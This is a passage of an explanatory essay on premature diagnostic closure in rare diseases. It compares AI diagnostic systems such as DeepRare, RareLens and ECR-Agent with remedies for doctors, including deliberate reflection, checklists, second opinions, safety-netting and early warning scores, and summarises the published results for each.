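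Results from an AI system show more clearly how much a missing test can reduce diagnostic accuracy. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, which combines a language model with more than 40 tools for searching medical sources and analysing genes. Given the signs and symptoms of 168 patients at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 39.9% of cases. When it also had their genetic data, it did so in 69.1%. The system and the patients were the same, so the improvement came from the genetic data, which a doctor couldn't have obtained by thinking again about the symptoms.

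Some patients have a disease that no one has described yet. Researchers discover about 260 to 280 rare genetic diseases a year, and even a perfect reasoner can't name a disease before it has been described. Premature closure can still do harm in these cases, because a wrong diagnosis ends a search that the doctor might have kept open by admitting that the case was unexplained.

### Published cases and hospital patients

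A model's accuracy on rare diseases depends heavily on where the test cases come from. Doctors write case reports after they know the diagnosis, and they tend to include the findings that led to it. The report may also be in the model's training data, along with the answer. Hospital records contain more irrelevant detail and are less likely to be in the training data.

In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 145 patients from a Boston hospital. They used software to search the notes of 1,000 patients for rare diseases, and four medical students checked the results. The software then turned each patient's discharge summary into a list of about 128 findings, far more than in the usual public collections. Given this list, the models had to name the ten most likely rare diseases.

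The best of the five models, Llama 3.3 70B, included the patient's disease in its ten guesses for 35% of patients and ranked it first for 19%. The corresponding figures for OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical model built on an earlier Llama, were 26% and 11%. All five are open models, and newer models have since outperformed them.

Eiz AlDin and colleagues blame most failures on poor ranking, because patients usually had at least one finding from the disease's known profile. This is weak evidence, since a single finding can belong to more than 1,000 rare diseases. The test may also have been unfair in places. A rare disease in a patient's notes isn't necessarily the reason for that hospital stay, so many of the 128 findings could have had another cause. No doctors attempted the same task.

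The models were better at recognising a rare disease when the patient's findings closely matched the textbook profile. They did poorly on unusual presentations, which are also the ones that doctors miss.

Specialised systems do better, but their results vary just as much from one set of cases to another. DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 78% of one set of 40 published cases, 58% of cases from Xinhua Hospital and 29% of cases from the Boston hospital. Zhao and colleagues, who developed DeepRare, call cases from research papers relatively easy.

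DeepRare also outperformed five experienced rare-disease physicians on 163 Xinhua cases, ranking the right disease first in 64.4% of cases, compared with 54.6% for the physicians. The physicians could use search engines but saw only a standardised list of findings, not the original notes or the patient. The researchers started with 200 cases and removed 37 that physicians considered unreasonable because the notes contained too little information. The comparison therefore leaves out the cases in which a doctor or model most needs to ask for more information.

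Other systems don't follow the same pattern. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) introduced liteOdyssey, in which a general language model follows a diagnostic procedure that experts helped to write. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes RareSeek-R1, a model trained on medical texts and hospital records. The table shows how often each system ranked the correct disease first.

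| System | Published or curated cases | Hospital patients | What it received for the hospital patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRare | 78% | 58% (Shanghai), 29% (Boston) | List of findings |
| liteOdyssey | 59% | 20% | Clinical features |
| GPT-5 | 35% | 58% | Full written record |
| RareSeek-R1 | 39% | 72% | Full written record |

The liteOdyssey figure for hospital patients comes from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for people who remain undiagnosed after ordinary investigation, so a low score is unsurprising. The procedure and its tools raised accuracy on the public cases by 33 percentage points over GPT-5.4 alone, but on the network's patients they added less than four points over GPT-5.3 alone.

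GPT-5 and RareSeek-R1 did better on hospital patients because they were given the whole record. In another set of hospital cases, RareSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 68% to 19% when Yang and colleagues replaced the record with an automatically extracted list of findings. The full record includes how the illness developed, how the patient responded to treatment, scan results and sometimes a genetic test result.

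A genetic result is in the record because someone already suspected a genetic disease. A high score on such records shows that a model can interpret an advanced investigation, but not that it would have started one. RareSeek-R1 named the correct disease in 47.5% of cases from the patient's main complaint alone, which suggests that it doesn't need every test. But it had trained on other records from the same hospitals and may have learned which diseases are common there.

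### Would a model suspect a rare disease at the first visit?

RareLens separates the first visit from later ones. It combines the answers of several language models, and another program learns from past cases how much weight to give each. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *RareLens* that the system ranked the right disease first in 65.5% of cases using only the history and physical examination, and in 88.4% once test results were available. GPT-5 scored 57.1% and 81.0%, respectively.

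Many of these cases come from published reports, so the scores may be too high for both systems. Even with the test results removed, a case report also differs from a real first visit because its author chose which parts of the history to mention after learning the diagnosis.

RareLens also estimates whether a patient has any rare disease. In the main test, it flagged 77.8% of patients with a rare disease and 6.5% of the others. About 82% of the flagged patients had a rare disease, but 27% of all patients in the test had one, a much higher share than in an ordinary clinic.

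Suppose one patient in 100 at a first visit has an unrecognised rare disease. Among 10,000 patients, RareLens would flag about 78 of the 100 who have one and about 640 of the 9,900 who don't, so about one flagged patient in nine would have a rare disease. That may still justify a cheap blood test or a closer look at the history, but sending every flagged patient to a specialist centre could make everyone wait longer.

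The same base-rate problem complicates the comparison with doctors. Twenty-three physicians from ten hospitals assessed cases from a separate collection in which 29% of patients had a rare disease. Working alone, they recognised 37% of the rare cases as rare, while RareLens recognised 78%. With its help, they recognised 57%. A physician who expected rare diseases to be as uncommon in this test as in an ordinary clinic would suspect them too seldom, even if that expectation works well for her own patients. The gap therefore probably overstates how much doctors miss through poor reasoning, though it is too large to dismiss.

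### Language models and Exomiser

Geneticists had diagnostic software long before they had language models. Exomiser, for example, ranks candidate diseases by comparing a standardised list of a patient's findings with known disease profiles. It can also use the patient's genetic variants. A diagnosis from an earlier consultation doesn't bias its ranking, but the ranking depends on someone entering the right findings.

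Early comparisons favoured the diagnostic tool Exomiser over language models such as GPT-4o and OpenAI o1, and *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy…* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2025) found that language models still lagged behind such tools. Newer results depend on the input. On 283 hospital records, GPT-5 ranked the right disease first 57.8% of the time and Exomiser only 4.6%. On curated lists of findings, the gap narrowed to 35.3% against 23.2%. On another curated collection of 5,213 cases, Exomiser scored 27.0%, while RareSeek-R1 scored 21.0% until its developers connected it to a database of genes and diseases.

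Exomiser's poor result on hospital records is weak evidence about its method of matching. It can't read a record, so another program first had to extract the findings, and that program also picked up many irrelevant ones. Yang and colleagues tested how much the irrelevant findings mattered, using patients who had more than four findings typical of their disease. Exomiser ranked the right disease in its top five for 13.4% of these patients when given every extracted finding, and for 42.7% when given only the typical ones.

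A tidier list may not produce the same gain in practice. The researchers could pick out the typical findings only because they already knew the diagnosis. When the diagnosis is unknown, most of the work of reaching it is deciding which of a hundred findings matter.

DeepRare has the same difficulty even though Exomiser is one of its tools. Three specialists reviewed 200 of its failures and attributed 41% to weighing findings wrongly. For instance, it gave too much weight to a positive antibody test that occurs in many diseases and too little to a very low enzyme level that points to only a few. In another 38.5%, it chose a disease that closely resembles the right one. Factual errors in its reasoning accounted for only 2.5%. The specialists knew the right answers, so hindsight may have influenced them. Still, the pattern resembles the one in MedEinst, where models often mentioned the decisive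 finding and kept the wrong diagnosis anyway.

### Do patients get a diagnosis sooner?

The closest evidence on delay comes from a study of RaDaR, a language model for rare diseases. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 113 patients at two Beijing hospitals. They gave RaDaR the information available at each visit and noted when the correct disease first appeared on its list of up to ten. They compared this with when a doctor first recorded suspecting that disease.

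RaDaR listed the disease before the doctors suspected it in 61% of cases, at the same visit in 26%, and not at all in 13%. On average, it was 1.87 months ahead. The researchers also report that it saved 50% of the time between a patient's arrival at the hospital and the doctors' suspicion. This figure averages each patient's percentage, so a week saved out of two counts as much as a year saved out of two. In total time, the saving was about a third, an average of 1.87 months out of 5.8.

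Saving 1.87 months would have shortened these patients' search by only about 4%. They had waited an average of 46 months from first symptoms to suspicion, and 40 of those months passed before they reached either hospital. Even that small saving would have required doctors to act at once on the right suggestion and ignore up to nine others. Every patient in the study had a rare disease, so it can't show how many people without one doctors using the same lists would have sent for unnecessary tests.

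An AI system might save much more time in the 40 months before patients reach the specialist hospital, but RaDaR didn't receive records from that period. Those records are probably vaguer, and RaDaR does worse with only vague information. In cases from published reports, it listed the correct disease among its first five suggestions 42.5% of the time when the decisive evidence was missing and 70.3% when it was present. DeepRare's developers acknowledge that their system mainly serves patients who already suspect a rare disease, but much of the delay occurs before anyone suspects one.

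RaDaR also improved doctors' answers in a randomised trial. Of the 84 physicians who enrolled, 76 completed the trial, each with five cases. Those with RaDaR and internet search were 21 percentage points more accurate than those with internet search alone. This is good evidence that doctors can use the suggestions, but the trial did not test whether patients would be diagnosed sooner.

*Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis*, a February 2026 BMJ commentary on DeepRare, concluded that the system's clinical impact "remains to be proven". The developers of RareLens write that only prospective studies can show whether their system shortens the search for a diagnosis. Such a study could give the system to some clinics and not others, then follow all their patients from the first visit. It would need to count how many have a correct diagnosis after a year and how many had needless referrals.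 The average time to diagnosis would be a poor measure of success, because a system that solved many cases left undiagnosed for 20 years would raise the average.

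## Which remedies work for doctors?

Medicine has two main ways to keep a doctor from settling on a diagnosis too early. One is to change how she thinks, through structured reflection, training about biases or a checklist. The other is to have a second doctor, a specialist centre, the patient or a fixed rule prompt a review of the case, even if she is sure of her answer.

Researchers have tested reflection and checklists mostly on written cases, and the gains are small. Second opinions can change many diagnoses, and more of the evidence for them comes from real patients. But second opinions take more staff time and often reach only patients whose doctors already have doubts.

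### Deliberate reflection

Deliberate reflection is a procedure for re-examining a first impression. Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues (2022), in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, describe the steps:

1. Read the case and give a first diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it.
3. List the findings that speak against it.
4. List the findings you would expect if it were true, but which are absent.
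5. Name an alternative diagnosis and repeat steps 2 to 4, then do the same for another.
6. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose one.

The table applies these steps to an invented patient, a man with known heart failure who suddenly becomes short of breath. He had a knee operation two weeks ago, his heart is racing, and breathing in hurts.

| Diagnosis | Findings for | Findings against | Expected but absent |
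|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure (first impression) | Known heart failure, breathlessness | Sudden onset, pain on breathing in | Weight gain, crackling sounds in the lungs |
| Pulmonary embolism | Sudden onset, pain on breathing in, racing heart, recent operation | None | Swelling in one leg |
| Pneumonia | Breathlessness, pain on breathing in | Sudden onset | Fever, cough |

The last column matters because absent findings are easy to overlook. The man's steady weight doesn't stand out in his notes until someone asks how heart failure should have changed it. By the end of the exercise, the doctor has a good reason to test for an embolism, even though she has no new information.

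Reflection can help doctors resist a misleading first impression. In a 2010 experiment by Mamede, second-year residents who diagnosed quickly tended to confuse new cases with similar ones they had just seen, and reflecting on the cases improved their diagnoses. *From Classroom to Clinic*, a December 2025 review of orthopaedic teaching, describes an experiment in which 79 residents read written cases that came with a referring doctor's diagnosis. When that diagnosis was misleading, residents confirmed it in 17.6% of cases with reflection, down from 25.9%. When it was correct, reflection raised their accuracy from 49.1% to 62.0%, so it wasn't simply making them reject the referring doctor's diagnosis more often.

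Prakash, who led the mannequin simulations described earlier, also reviewed 44 studies and pooled the results on reflection. Guided reflection improved diagnostic decisions by 0.38 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.23 to 0.52. If scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor who reflects would do better than about 65% of doctors who don't.

The estimate is lower for a wider range of reasoning tools. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and Gunput, 2022) pooled 26 studies of tools that doctors could use on the job, after excluding three others that first trained participants with the tool. The gain in accuracy was 0.20 standard deviations, which would put the average user ahead of about 58% of non-users. Staal and colleagues call this small but clinically important, and they found no type of participant or tool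 with a clearly larger benefit.

Reflection seems to help only when people have relevant knowledge to draw on. *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly, 2016) reviewed earlier studies and concluded that guided reflection consistently helped. But *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) found no benefit. The trial randomly assigned 186 students to diagnose four written cases by first impression or after reflecting on either two or six alternatives. Students who gave their first impression got 47% right, while those who reflected got 42% right with two alternatives and 41% with six. The differences between the first group and the other two could be due to chance.

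The students who reflected listed the right diagnosis in about 70% of cases but often didn't choose it. Listing several diagnoses gives more chances to include the right one, so the 70% figure isn't evidence of better reasoning. It does show that many students thought of the right diagnosis and then weighed the evidence wrongly. The students replaced a wrong diagnosis with a right one 30 times and a right one with a wrong one 40 times.

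More experienced doctors may benefit more from deliberate reflection. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) describes another experiment by Mamede in which reflection made residents more accurate on complex cases and students less accurate. But reflection did help some students in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019), which tested 61 final-year students on pictures of skin conditions. Those who reflected finished with 49.7% correct, compared with 38.4% for those who did a crossword instead. The reflecting group was already about five points ahead before the exercise, so reflection accounts for only about six of the eleven points.

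Reflection did not reduce the students' overconfidence. On the six hardest pictures, students who reflected rated their confidence at 59% on average but were right 23% of the time. This limits reflection as a safeguard, since a doctor who is still overconfident afterwards has little reason to ask for help.

The exercise took three and a half minutes per picture. A doctor who did it for 20 patients a day would need an extra 70 minutes, so she would have to recognise the difficult cases and save it for them. She can't easily make it a habit either. Kuhn and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to teach the procedure through experts' worked examples failed.

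All these experiments used written cases or pictures. Hartigan and colleagues do mention hospital doctors who used a reflection tool to review why patients had been readmitted. Readmissions within 30 days then fell and stayed lower, but the doctors had changed how they planned discharges, so this is weak evidence about diagnosis.

### Training about biases

Another approach is to teach doctors which biases to expect and how to counter them. One way to counter a bias is a cognitive forcing strategy, a rule that a doctor applies to her own thinking when a particular error is common. For example, after finding one fracture on a hand X-ray, she makes herself look for a second.

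*Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) compared 145 medical students who took a 90-minute seminar of this kind with 46 who didn't. In an exam at the end of their four-week rotation, some cases had two correct diagnoses, such as a broken bone in the hand and a dislocated finger joint. The trained students searched for the second diagnosis in 52% of these cases, and the untrained students in 48%. When the right answer was an uncommon disease, 45% of each group found it.

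In cases with no second diagnosis to find, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others reported one anyway. The difference wasn't significant, but both figures are high. Just telling students to keep looking may produce more false alarms if they can't distinguish a real second injury from an imaginary one.

The trial could have missed a modest benefit, since it had only enough students to detect a difference of about 20 percentage points. The researchers also didn't assign students at random. But other tests have had similar results. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes a randomised trial of a memory aid called SLOW. The aid prompts doctors to ask how sure they are, what data are missing and what would follow if the opposite were true. It had no effect on accuracy in written cases among participants ranging from students to senior doctors.

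Slowing down doesn't help much by itself either. In *Diagnostic Errors*, a 2022 study of trainees in oral and facial surgery, one group had 15 minutes for a set of written cases and another had 30. The group with more time spent 68 seconds per case, compared with 52 in the other group, and made no fewer errors. Hartigan and colleagues found the same in several studies of residents and emergency doctors.

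Bias training is still common. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, presents a lecture for first-year residents and describes the research as mixed but tending to show a benefit. This summary is more favourable than the results of the trials above, partly because it covers many kinds of outcome. Hartigan and colleagues report that training often improves doctors' knowledge of biases or their confidence in spotting them, but doctors can improve in either way without making fewer errors.

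One cited exception is a randomised trial in which mental health professionals were trained to avoid particular errors in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children. The trained group made fewer errors on written cases designed to provoke those mistakes. The training covered one disorder, so it may have worked by teaching people what to look for.

### Why specific knowledge may do more

A reminder such as "what else could it be?" works only if the doctor remembers to ask it while the familiar diagnosis still feels right, and can answer it. A prompt that names an alternative diagnosis and the finding that would reveal it gives her the answer and something to check. Norman (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, reported small but consistent benefits from helping doctors reorganise their knowledge.

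The best test of this is *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, the Brazilian experiment described earlier. On cases meant to mislead them, residents who had practised telling the relevant diseases apart scored 0.40 out of 1, compared with 0.24 for the others. Practice made no significant difference on cases that weren't meant to mislead them.

This is a larger gain than most reflection experiments report, but even the prepared residents got more than half of the diagnoses wrong. The researchers tested them on written cases only a week later, so it isn't clear how long the protection lasts. Practice on jaundice doesn't prepare a doctor for chest pain, so she would need similar training for every common group of look-alike diseases.

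Computers could make that much practice affordable. *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback*, a January 2026 study, followed 1,066 students at five North American medical schools through 12,400 simulated cases. The students made fewer misdiagnoses with practice, and their explanations and choice of tests improved. But the study had no control group, and first- and second-year students would probably have improved anyway.

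### Checklists

AHRQ divides diagnostic checklists into two types. A content checklist supplies medical knowledge, such as the steps for reading an electrocardiogram (ECG) or the diseases that can cause dizziness. A process checklist contains general questions, such as whether the doctor has taken a complete history or considered alternatives.

*Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, by Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, covers 14 tests of whether checklists reduce errors. Seven showed an improvement, six showed none and one had mixed results. Two of the six randomised trials found a benefit, compared with four of the five before-and-after studies. The before-and-after studies are less rigorous because people in them may improve from more practice or a second look rather than from the checklist.

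Both of the successful randomised trials used checklists. In the one that dealt directly with this problem, doctors who rechecked their reading of an ECG with a checklist corrected 27% of their errors, while those without one corrected 4%. In the other, readers of chest X-rays found 50.1% of the abnormalities with a checklist and 41.9% without.

Al-Khafaji and colleagues also compared checklists by what the doctor has to do. Checklists that specify tasks, such as measuring the intervals on an ECG, reduced errors in five of seven studies. Those aimed at thinking, such as listing alternatives or pausing to consider biases, did so in four of ten. This only weakly suggests that task checklists work better, because the numbers are small and some studies count in both groups. But it fits the evidence on bias training, as do the mixed results for TWED, a thinking checklist that raised students'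 scores in a study with five cases but not in a similar study with ten. *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a January 2026 review, still gives TWED as an example of how a checklist can prompt doctors to look beyond the obvious diagnosis.

Even a list of relevant diseases can do harm. AHRQ describes an experiment in which students used either a list of possible diagnoses or a general checklist for avoiding bias. On difficult cases, the list of diagnoses improved accuracy, but the general checklist didn't. On easy cases, using a checklist made the students less accurate, since a list of alternatives can lead people to reject an obvious answer that is right.

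Almost all of these studies took place outside ordinary care. AHRQ's *Content-Specific Checklists*, a table comparing the main trials, includes only one in a clinical setting. In that trial, seven doctors examined 53 patients and then read aloud a card listing about 22 possible causes of the patient's main symptom. Seven other doctors treated 47 patients as usual. The doctors with cards considered nearly twice as many diagnoses, 6.5 compared with 3.4. They made errors with 11.2% of their patients, compared with 17.8% in the other group, but the difference was not significant and, with so few doctors, could easily be chance.

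Reading the card corrected a wrong diagnosis in only one patient, whose swollen legs turned out to be a side effect of medicines. Reading the cards therefore can't explain most of the gap, though knowing that a card was coming may have made the doctors more careful. The cards took only 80 seconds each on average, led to an extra test for one patient, and never made a doctor abandon a correct diagnosis.

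Busy doctors may not use a checklist even when they are offered one. A US teaching hospital offered its doctors a checklist along with privacy screens, breathing exercises and other aids, and they used the checklist in 39% of shifts. They listed no more diagnoses than before, but the average number of laboratory tests per patient rose from 4.7 to 6.1.

### Second opinions and cross-checks

Changing the system around the doctor has a better record in trials. *Patient safety strategies targeted at diagnostic errors*, a 2013 review, found that such changes reduced diagnostic errors in 11 of 14 randomised trials. The evidence was strongest for technical systems, such as text-message alerts to doctors, though the studies gave no information about harms or costs. But *Taking a closer look*, a February 2026 report on a randomised trial of an app in urgent care, found that the app made no significant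 difference to diagnostic accuracy.

A second doctor has no first impression to defend and may know things the first doctor doesn't. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such et al., 2017) examined the records of 286 patients whom primary care clinicians had referred to the Mayo Clinic, a large US medical centre. The final diagnosis matched the original in 12% of cases, was a more precise version of it in 66%, and was distinctly different in 21%.

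Clinicians refer patients when they are unsure or when treatment isn't working, so the referred patients were more likely than other patients to have a wrong diagnosis. These figures therefore don't mean that a fifth of all diagnoses are wrong. Referral works worst for premature closure because a doctor who feels no doubt has little reason to refer, as in the angioedema example.

Patients can also seek a second opinion themselves. Meyer, Singh and Graber (2015) studied a US programme for such patients in *Evaluation of Outcomes from a National Patient-Initiated Second-Opinion Program*. The second opinion changed the diagnosis in about 15% of cases and the treatment in 37%. These patients had chosen to apply, so they aren't typical. A changed diagnosis also isn't necessarily a correct one, because the second doctor may be wrong.

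A second opinion adds less if it isn't independent, as with the copied labels in the previous section. Suppose (with invented numbers) that each of two doctors misses a disease in 20% of patients. If their errors are independent, both miss it in 4%. But if the second doctor sees the first diagnosis and accepts it without question half the time, both miss it in 12%. Real errors overlap even when the second doctor doesn't know the first opinion, because an unusual case can mislead both.

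One remedy is to get independent opinions. Hartigan and colleagues describe a study of breast cancer screening in which extra independent readings of mammograms modestly increased the number of cancers found. They report that second opinions on tissue samples and other images had more variable results. Each extra reading takes a specialist's time, and a second reader can raise false alarms.

Emergency departments have tested a quicker version with patients. In a trial mentioned by Hartigan and colleagues, Freund and colleagues (2018) had pairs of doctors at six French emergency departments cross-check their work by discussing their patients with each other three times a day. Adverse events affected 6.4% of patients during the periods with cross-checks and 10.7% during those without, a difference of about one patient in 23.

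The cross-checks followed a schedule, so they included patients whose diagnosis seemed obvious. This makes them better suited to catching premature closure than ordinary referral, which depends on a doctor having doubts. But the trial counted errors in treatment as well as diagnosis, so it doesn't show how many wrong diagnoses the cross-checks corrected.

### The Undiagnosed Diseases Network

The Undiagnosed Diseases Network, the US programme that supplied some of the test cases in the previous section, offers a far more intensive second opinion. Patients apply with a letter from a clinician, and a committee reviews their records. It accepts those who have objective signs of disease and a reasonable chance of getting an answer. These patients then see a team of specialists at one of the network's hospitals, often over several days. The network can sequence a patient's genome and use fruit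 flies or zebrafish to test whether a suspicious genetic variant causes disease.

Splinter, Adams and colleagues (2018) reported the network's early results in *Effect of Genetic Diagnosis on Patients with Previously Undiagnosed Disease*. The network accepted 601 of 1,519 applicants. By the time of the report, it had fully evaluated 382 and diagnosed 132 of them, or 35%. This is a high yield for people other doctors couldn't diagnose, but it excludes the 60% of applicants the network didn't accept.

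Only 15 of the 132 diagnoses came from clinical review alone, while 98 came from genetic sequencing. If earlier doctors had mainly failed to think hard enough about the information they had, new experts reading the same records should have solved more cases. In this group, new evidence led to many more diagnoses than rethinking the existing evidence did. That may not hold for ordinary patients with a wrong diagnosis, since people usually reach the network after their doctors have run out of explanations, not after a doctor has settled on the wrong explanation.

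About a fifth of the diagnoses led the network to recommend a change in treatment. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many patients would have been diagnosed elsewhere, or whether being diagnosed helped them live longer or better. Several days with a team of specialists is also far too expensive to offer to everyone with unexplained symptoms.

### Safety-netting

Family doctors often have to send patients home before the diagnosis is certain. Safety-netting means telling these patients what to expect, which changes mean they should come back, and how soon. Roger Neighbour, a British family doctor, introduced the idea in 1987 with three questions for doctors to ask themselves: What do I expect to happen if I'm right? How will I know if I'm wrong? What would I do then?

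A doctor might tell the patient with back pain from the first section that a disc problem should start to improve within a few weeks, and that he should come back the same day if he gets a fever, weakness in his legs or trouble passing urine. He leaves with a diagnosis that can still be revised. Telling him only to come back if he's worried would help much less, because he may not know that trouble passing urine could be related to his back.

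The advice takes a minute or two and needs no test, so by the reasoning behind the testing threshold, it is worth giving even when a serious disease is unlikely. But it leaves part of the search to the patient, who has to notice the change, remember the advice and be able to get another appointment. It also can't help with a disease that causes harm without warning signs.

There is little evidence on outcomes. *Effect of using an interactive booklet about childhood respiratory tract infections* (Francis, Butler and colleagues, 2009) reports a randomised trial with 558 children at 61 general practices in England and Wales. Some practices gave parents a booklet about how such infections usually develop and which signs should worry them. Doctors at those practices prescribed antibiotics for 19.5% of the children, compared with 40.8% at the other practices. Slightly fewer children in the booklet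 group came back within two weeks (12.9% compared with 16.2%), though this difference could be due to chance.

So the advice reduced treatment without causing a large increase in return visits. It may have made doctors more comfortable about waiting, which is valuable when most illnesses clear up by themselves. But serious illness is too rare among children with coughs for a trial of this size to show whether the booklet helped parents or doctors catch it sooner.

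### Escalation by fixed rules

A hospital can also decide in advance what will trigger a review, so that nobody has to doubt the diagnosis first. British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score, which gives points for abnormal breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness, and for needing extra oxygen. A total of 5 or more triggers an urgent review, and 7 or more triggers an emergency response.

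Suppose doctors are treating a man for a mild chest infection. He is breathing 22 times a minute (2 points), his oxygen level is 94% (1 point), his pulse is 112 (2 points) and his temperature is 38.2°C (1 point). His blood pressure and alertness are normal. None of these readings is extreme and each fits a chest infection, so a doctor could explain them away one at a time. Together they add up to 6 points, so someone has to review him urgently.

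*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (Hillman and colleagues, 2005) reports the largest randomised trial of this idea. Some of the 23 Australian hospitals in the trial set up emergency teams, which staff could call when a patient's vital signs crossed certain limits, and the rest continued as before. Calls rose to 8.7 per 1,000 admissions in the hospitals with teams, compared with 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care was about the same, at 5.3 per 1,000 with the teams and 5.9 without. One reason may be that staff often didn't call the team for patients who met the criteria.

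Later results from an automated system were better. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied a program that calculated each patient's risk from the hospital record. Specially trained nurses reviewed the alerts remotely and contacted the ward when necessary. Among patients whose risk crossed the threshold, the adjusted death rate within 30 days was 16% lower where the system was running. The hospitals adopted the system at different times, but the timing was not randomized, so other improvements may have contributed. The nurses also spared ward staff many of the false alarms, though reviewing the alerts took the nurses' own time.

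These systems detect patients who are getting worse, but that can happen even when the diagnosis is right, and a wrong diagnosis may do harm without changing the vital signs. An unexpected return visit is a more direct sign that the first diagnosis was wrong. Singh, Giardina and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Electronic health record-based surveillance of diagnostic errors in primary care*. Among the primary care visits they reviewed, they found a diagnostic error in 20.9% of those followed by an unplanned hospital stay within two weeks, 5.4% of those followed by another unscheduled visit, and 2.1% of those followed by neither.

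Reviewing every unplanned admission would therefore find about one error in five cases, while reviewing every return visit would find one in 19. Reviewing return visits may still be worthwhile if each review takes only a minute. In *Implementation of diagnostic pauses in the ambulatory setting*, clinicians received an alert to stop and reconsider the diagnosis when a patient came back to urgent care within two weeks. They responded to 82 of 135 alerts and reported doing something new after 13% of them. The pilot had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the alerts prevented any errors.

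*Development and Piloting of a Real-Time Ehr-Based Predictive Algorithm for Diagnostic Error* describes a score that combines several such signs, including early readmission, recent emergency visits and rising oxygen needs, to give each hospital patient a green, yellow or red flag. When the risk is high, the system encourages the treating doctors to take a "diagnostic time-out". Like the urgent care alerts, this prompts doctors to reflect when the first diagnosis is more likely to be wrong. But it still relies on the treating doctors to change their own minds. A rule could instead send the same flag to a doctor who hasn't yet formed an opinion.

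## Do the same remedies work inside an AI model?

Developers have built AI versions of some of these remedies. One system lists a patient's findings before judging them. Another has a language model play a panel of doctors, one of whom argues with the rest. A third is trained to leave a case open when the evidence is inconclusive. A remedy that works for doctors should work in AI models only if it addresses a cause of error that models share.

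### Different causes for similar mistakes

A doctor at the end of a night shift may be tired, rushed and influenced by the patient she saw an hour ago. A language model doesn't have these problems. Its internal settings normally stay fixed after training, so it handles the last patient as it would have handled the first. Nothing from one patient's conversation reaches the next unless the surrounding system passes it on. A model therefore doesn't need rest breaks, but developers can give a reasoning model more time to work before it answers. Reasoning helped models with puzzles such as the patient with no brain, but longer reasoning made some models easier to mislead with false claims.

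Models probably settle too early because of how they are trained. The medical text they learn from may exaggerate how common familiar patterns are, and their scoring rewards guesses. Asking a model to slow down changes neither the text nor the scoring.

Doctors and models seem to share two weaknesses. Both can fail to pick out the finding that separates two similar diseases, or hold on to an early answer when later evidence counts against it. Practice with look-alike diseases could therefore help a model, and so could a procedure that draws attention to neglected findings. A second opinion from the same model is less promising, because the second copy has had exactly the same training, whereas a second doctor has had different teachers and patients.

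### Structured reflection

Chen and colleagues, who created the MedEinst pairs, also built a system called ECR-Agent to reduce the errors that those pairs expose. It runs on Qwen3-32B, an open model, and its steps resemble deliberate reflection in doctors:

1. The model proposes five possible diagnoses from a first impression.
2. Separately, it summarises the case without favouring any diagnosis and marks each finding as present, absent or not mentioned.
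3. The system searches medical databases for findings that would distinguish the candidates, and the model works out which of them the patient's case matches or contradicts.
4. For each candidate, the model asks what else the patient should have if that diagnosis were right, then rereads the case to look for it.
5. The system scores the candidates. The model then chooses one, using the scores, its first impression and similar cases from an earlier training phase.

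The score rewards matches and penalises both contradictions and gaps:

**score = *a* × matching findings − *b* × conflicting findings − *c* × expected findings that the case doesn't contain**

The researchers set the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. The last term serves the same purpose as the "expected but absent" column in a doctor's reflection table.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the young smoker whose chest pain suggested a collapsed lung. ECR-Agent began with that diagnosis, then counted two things against it. The patient had once had a clot in his leg, and his notes mentioned no scan showing a collapsed lung. ECR-Agent then switched to pulmonary embolism, which was the official answer.

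The second of those reasons is weak. The notes didn't mention a scan, which is different from reporting a normal one. A doctor would usually want a scan before accepting an embolism too, but the system's summary of the evidence doesn't list a missing scan for that diagnosis. When a test hasn't been done, the best response is often to do it. ECR-Agent can only reread the text, so it can mistake a missing test for evidence against a disease.

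Overall, the system lowered the trap rate (how often a model that solved the original case repeats its diagnosis for the changed one) from 43% to 34%. Chen and colleagues added its parts one at a time, so their results show roughly where the gain came from. The table gives results per 100 pairs of cases.

| Set-up | Original case right | Of these: trapped | Of these: both cases right | Of these: third diagnosis | Trap rate |
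|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 40 | 17 | 12 | 11 | 43% |
| With structured reflection | 55 | 21 | 20 | 14 | 38% |
| With reflection and training cases | 69 | 23 | 24 | 22 | 34% |

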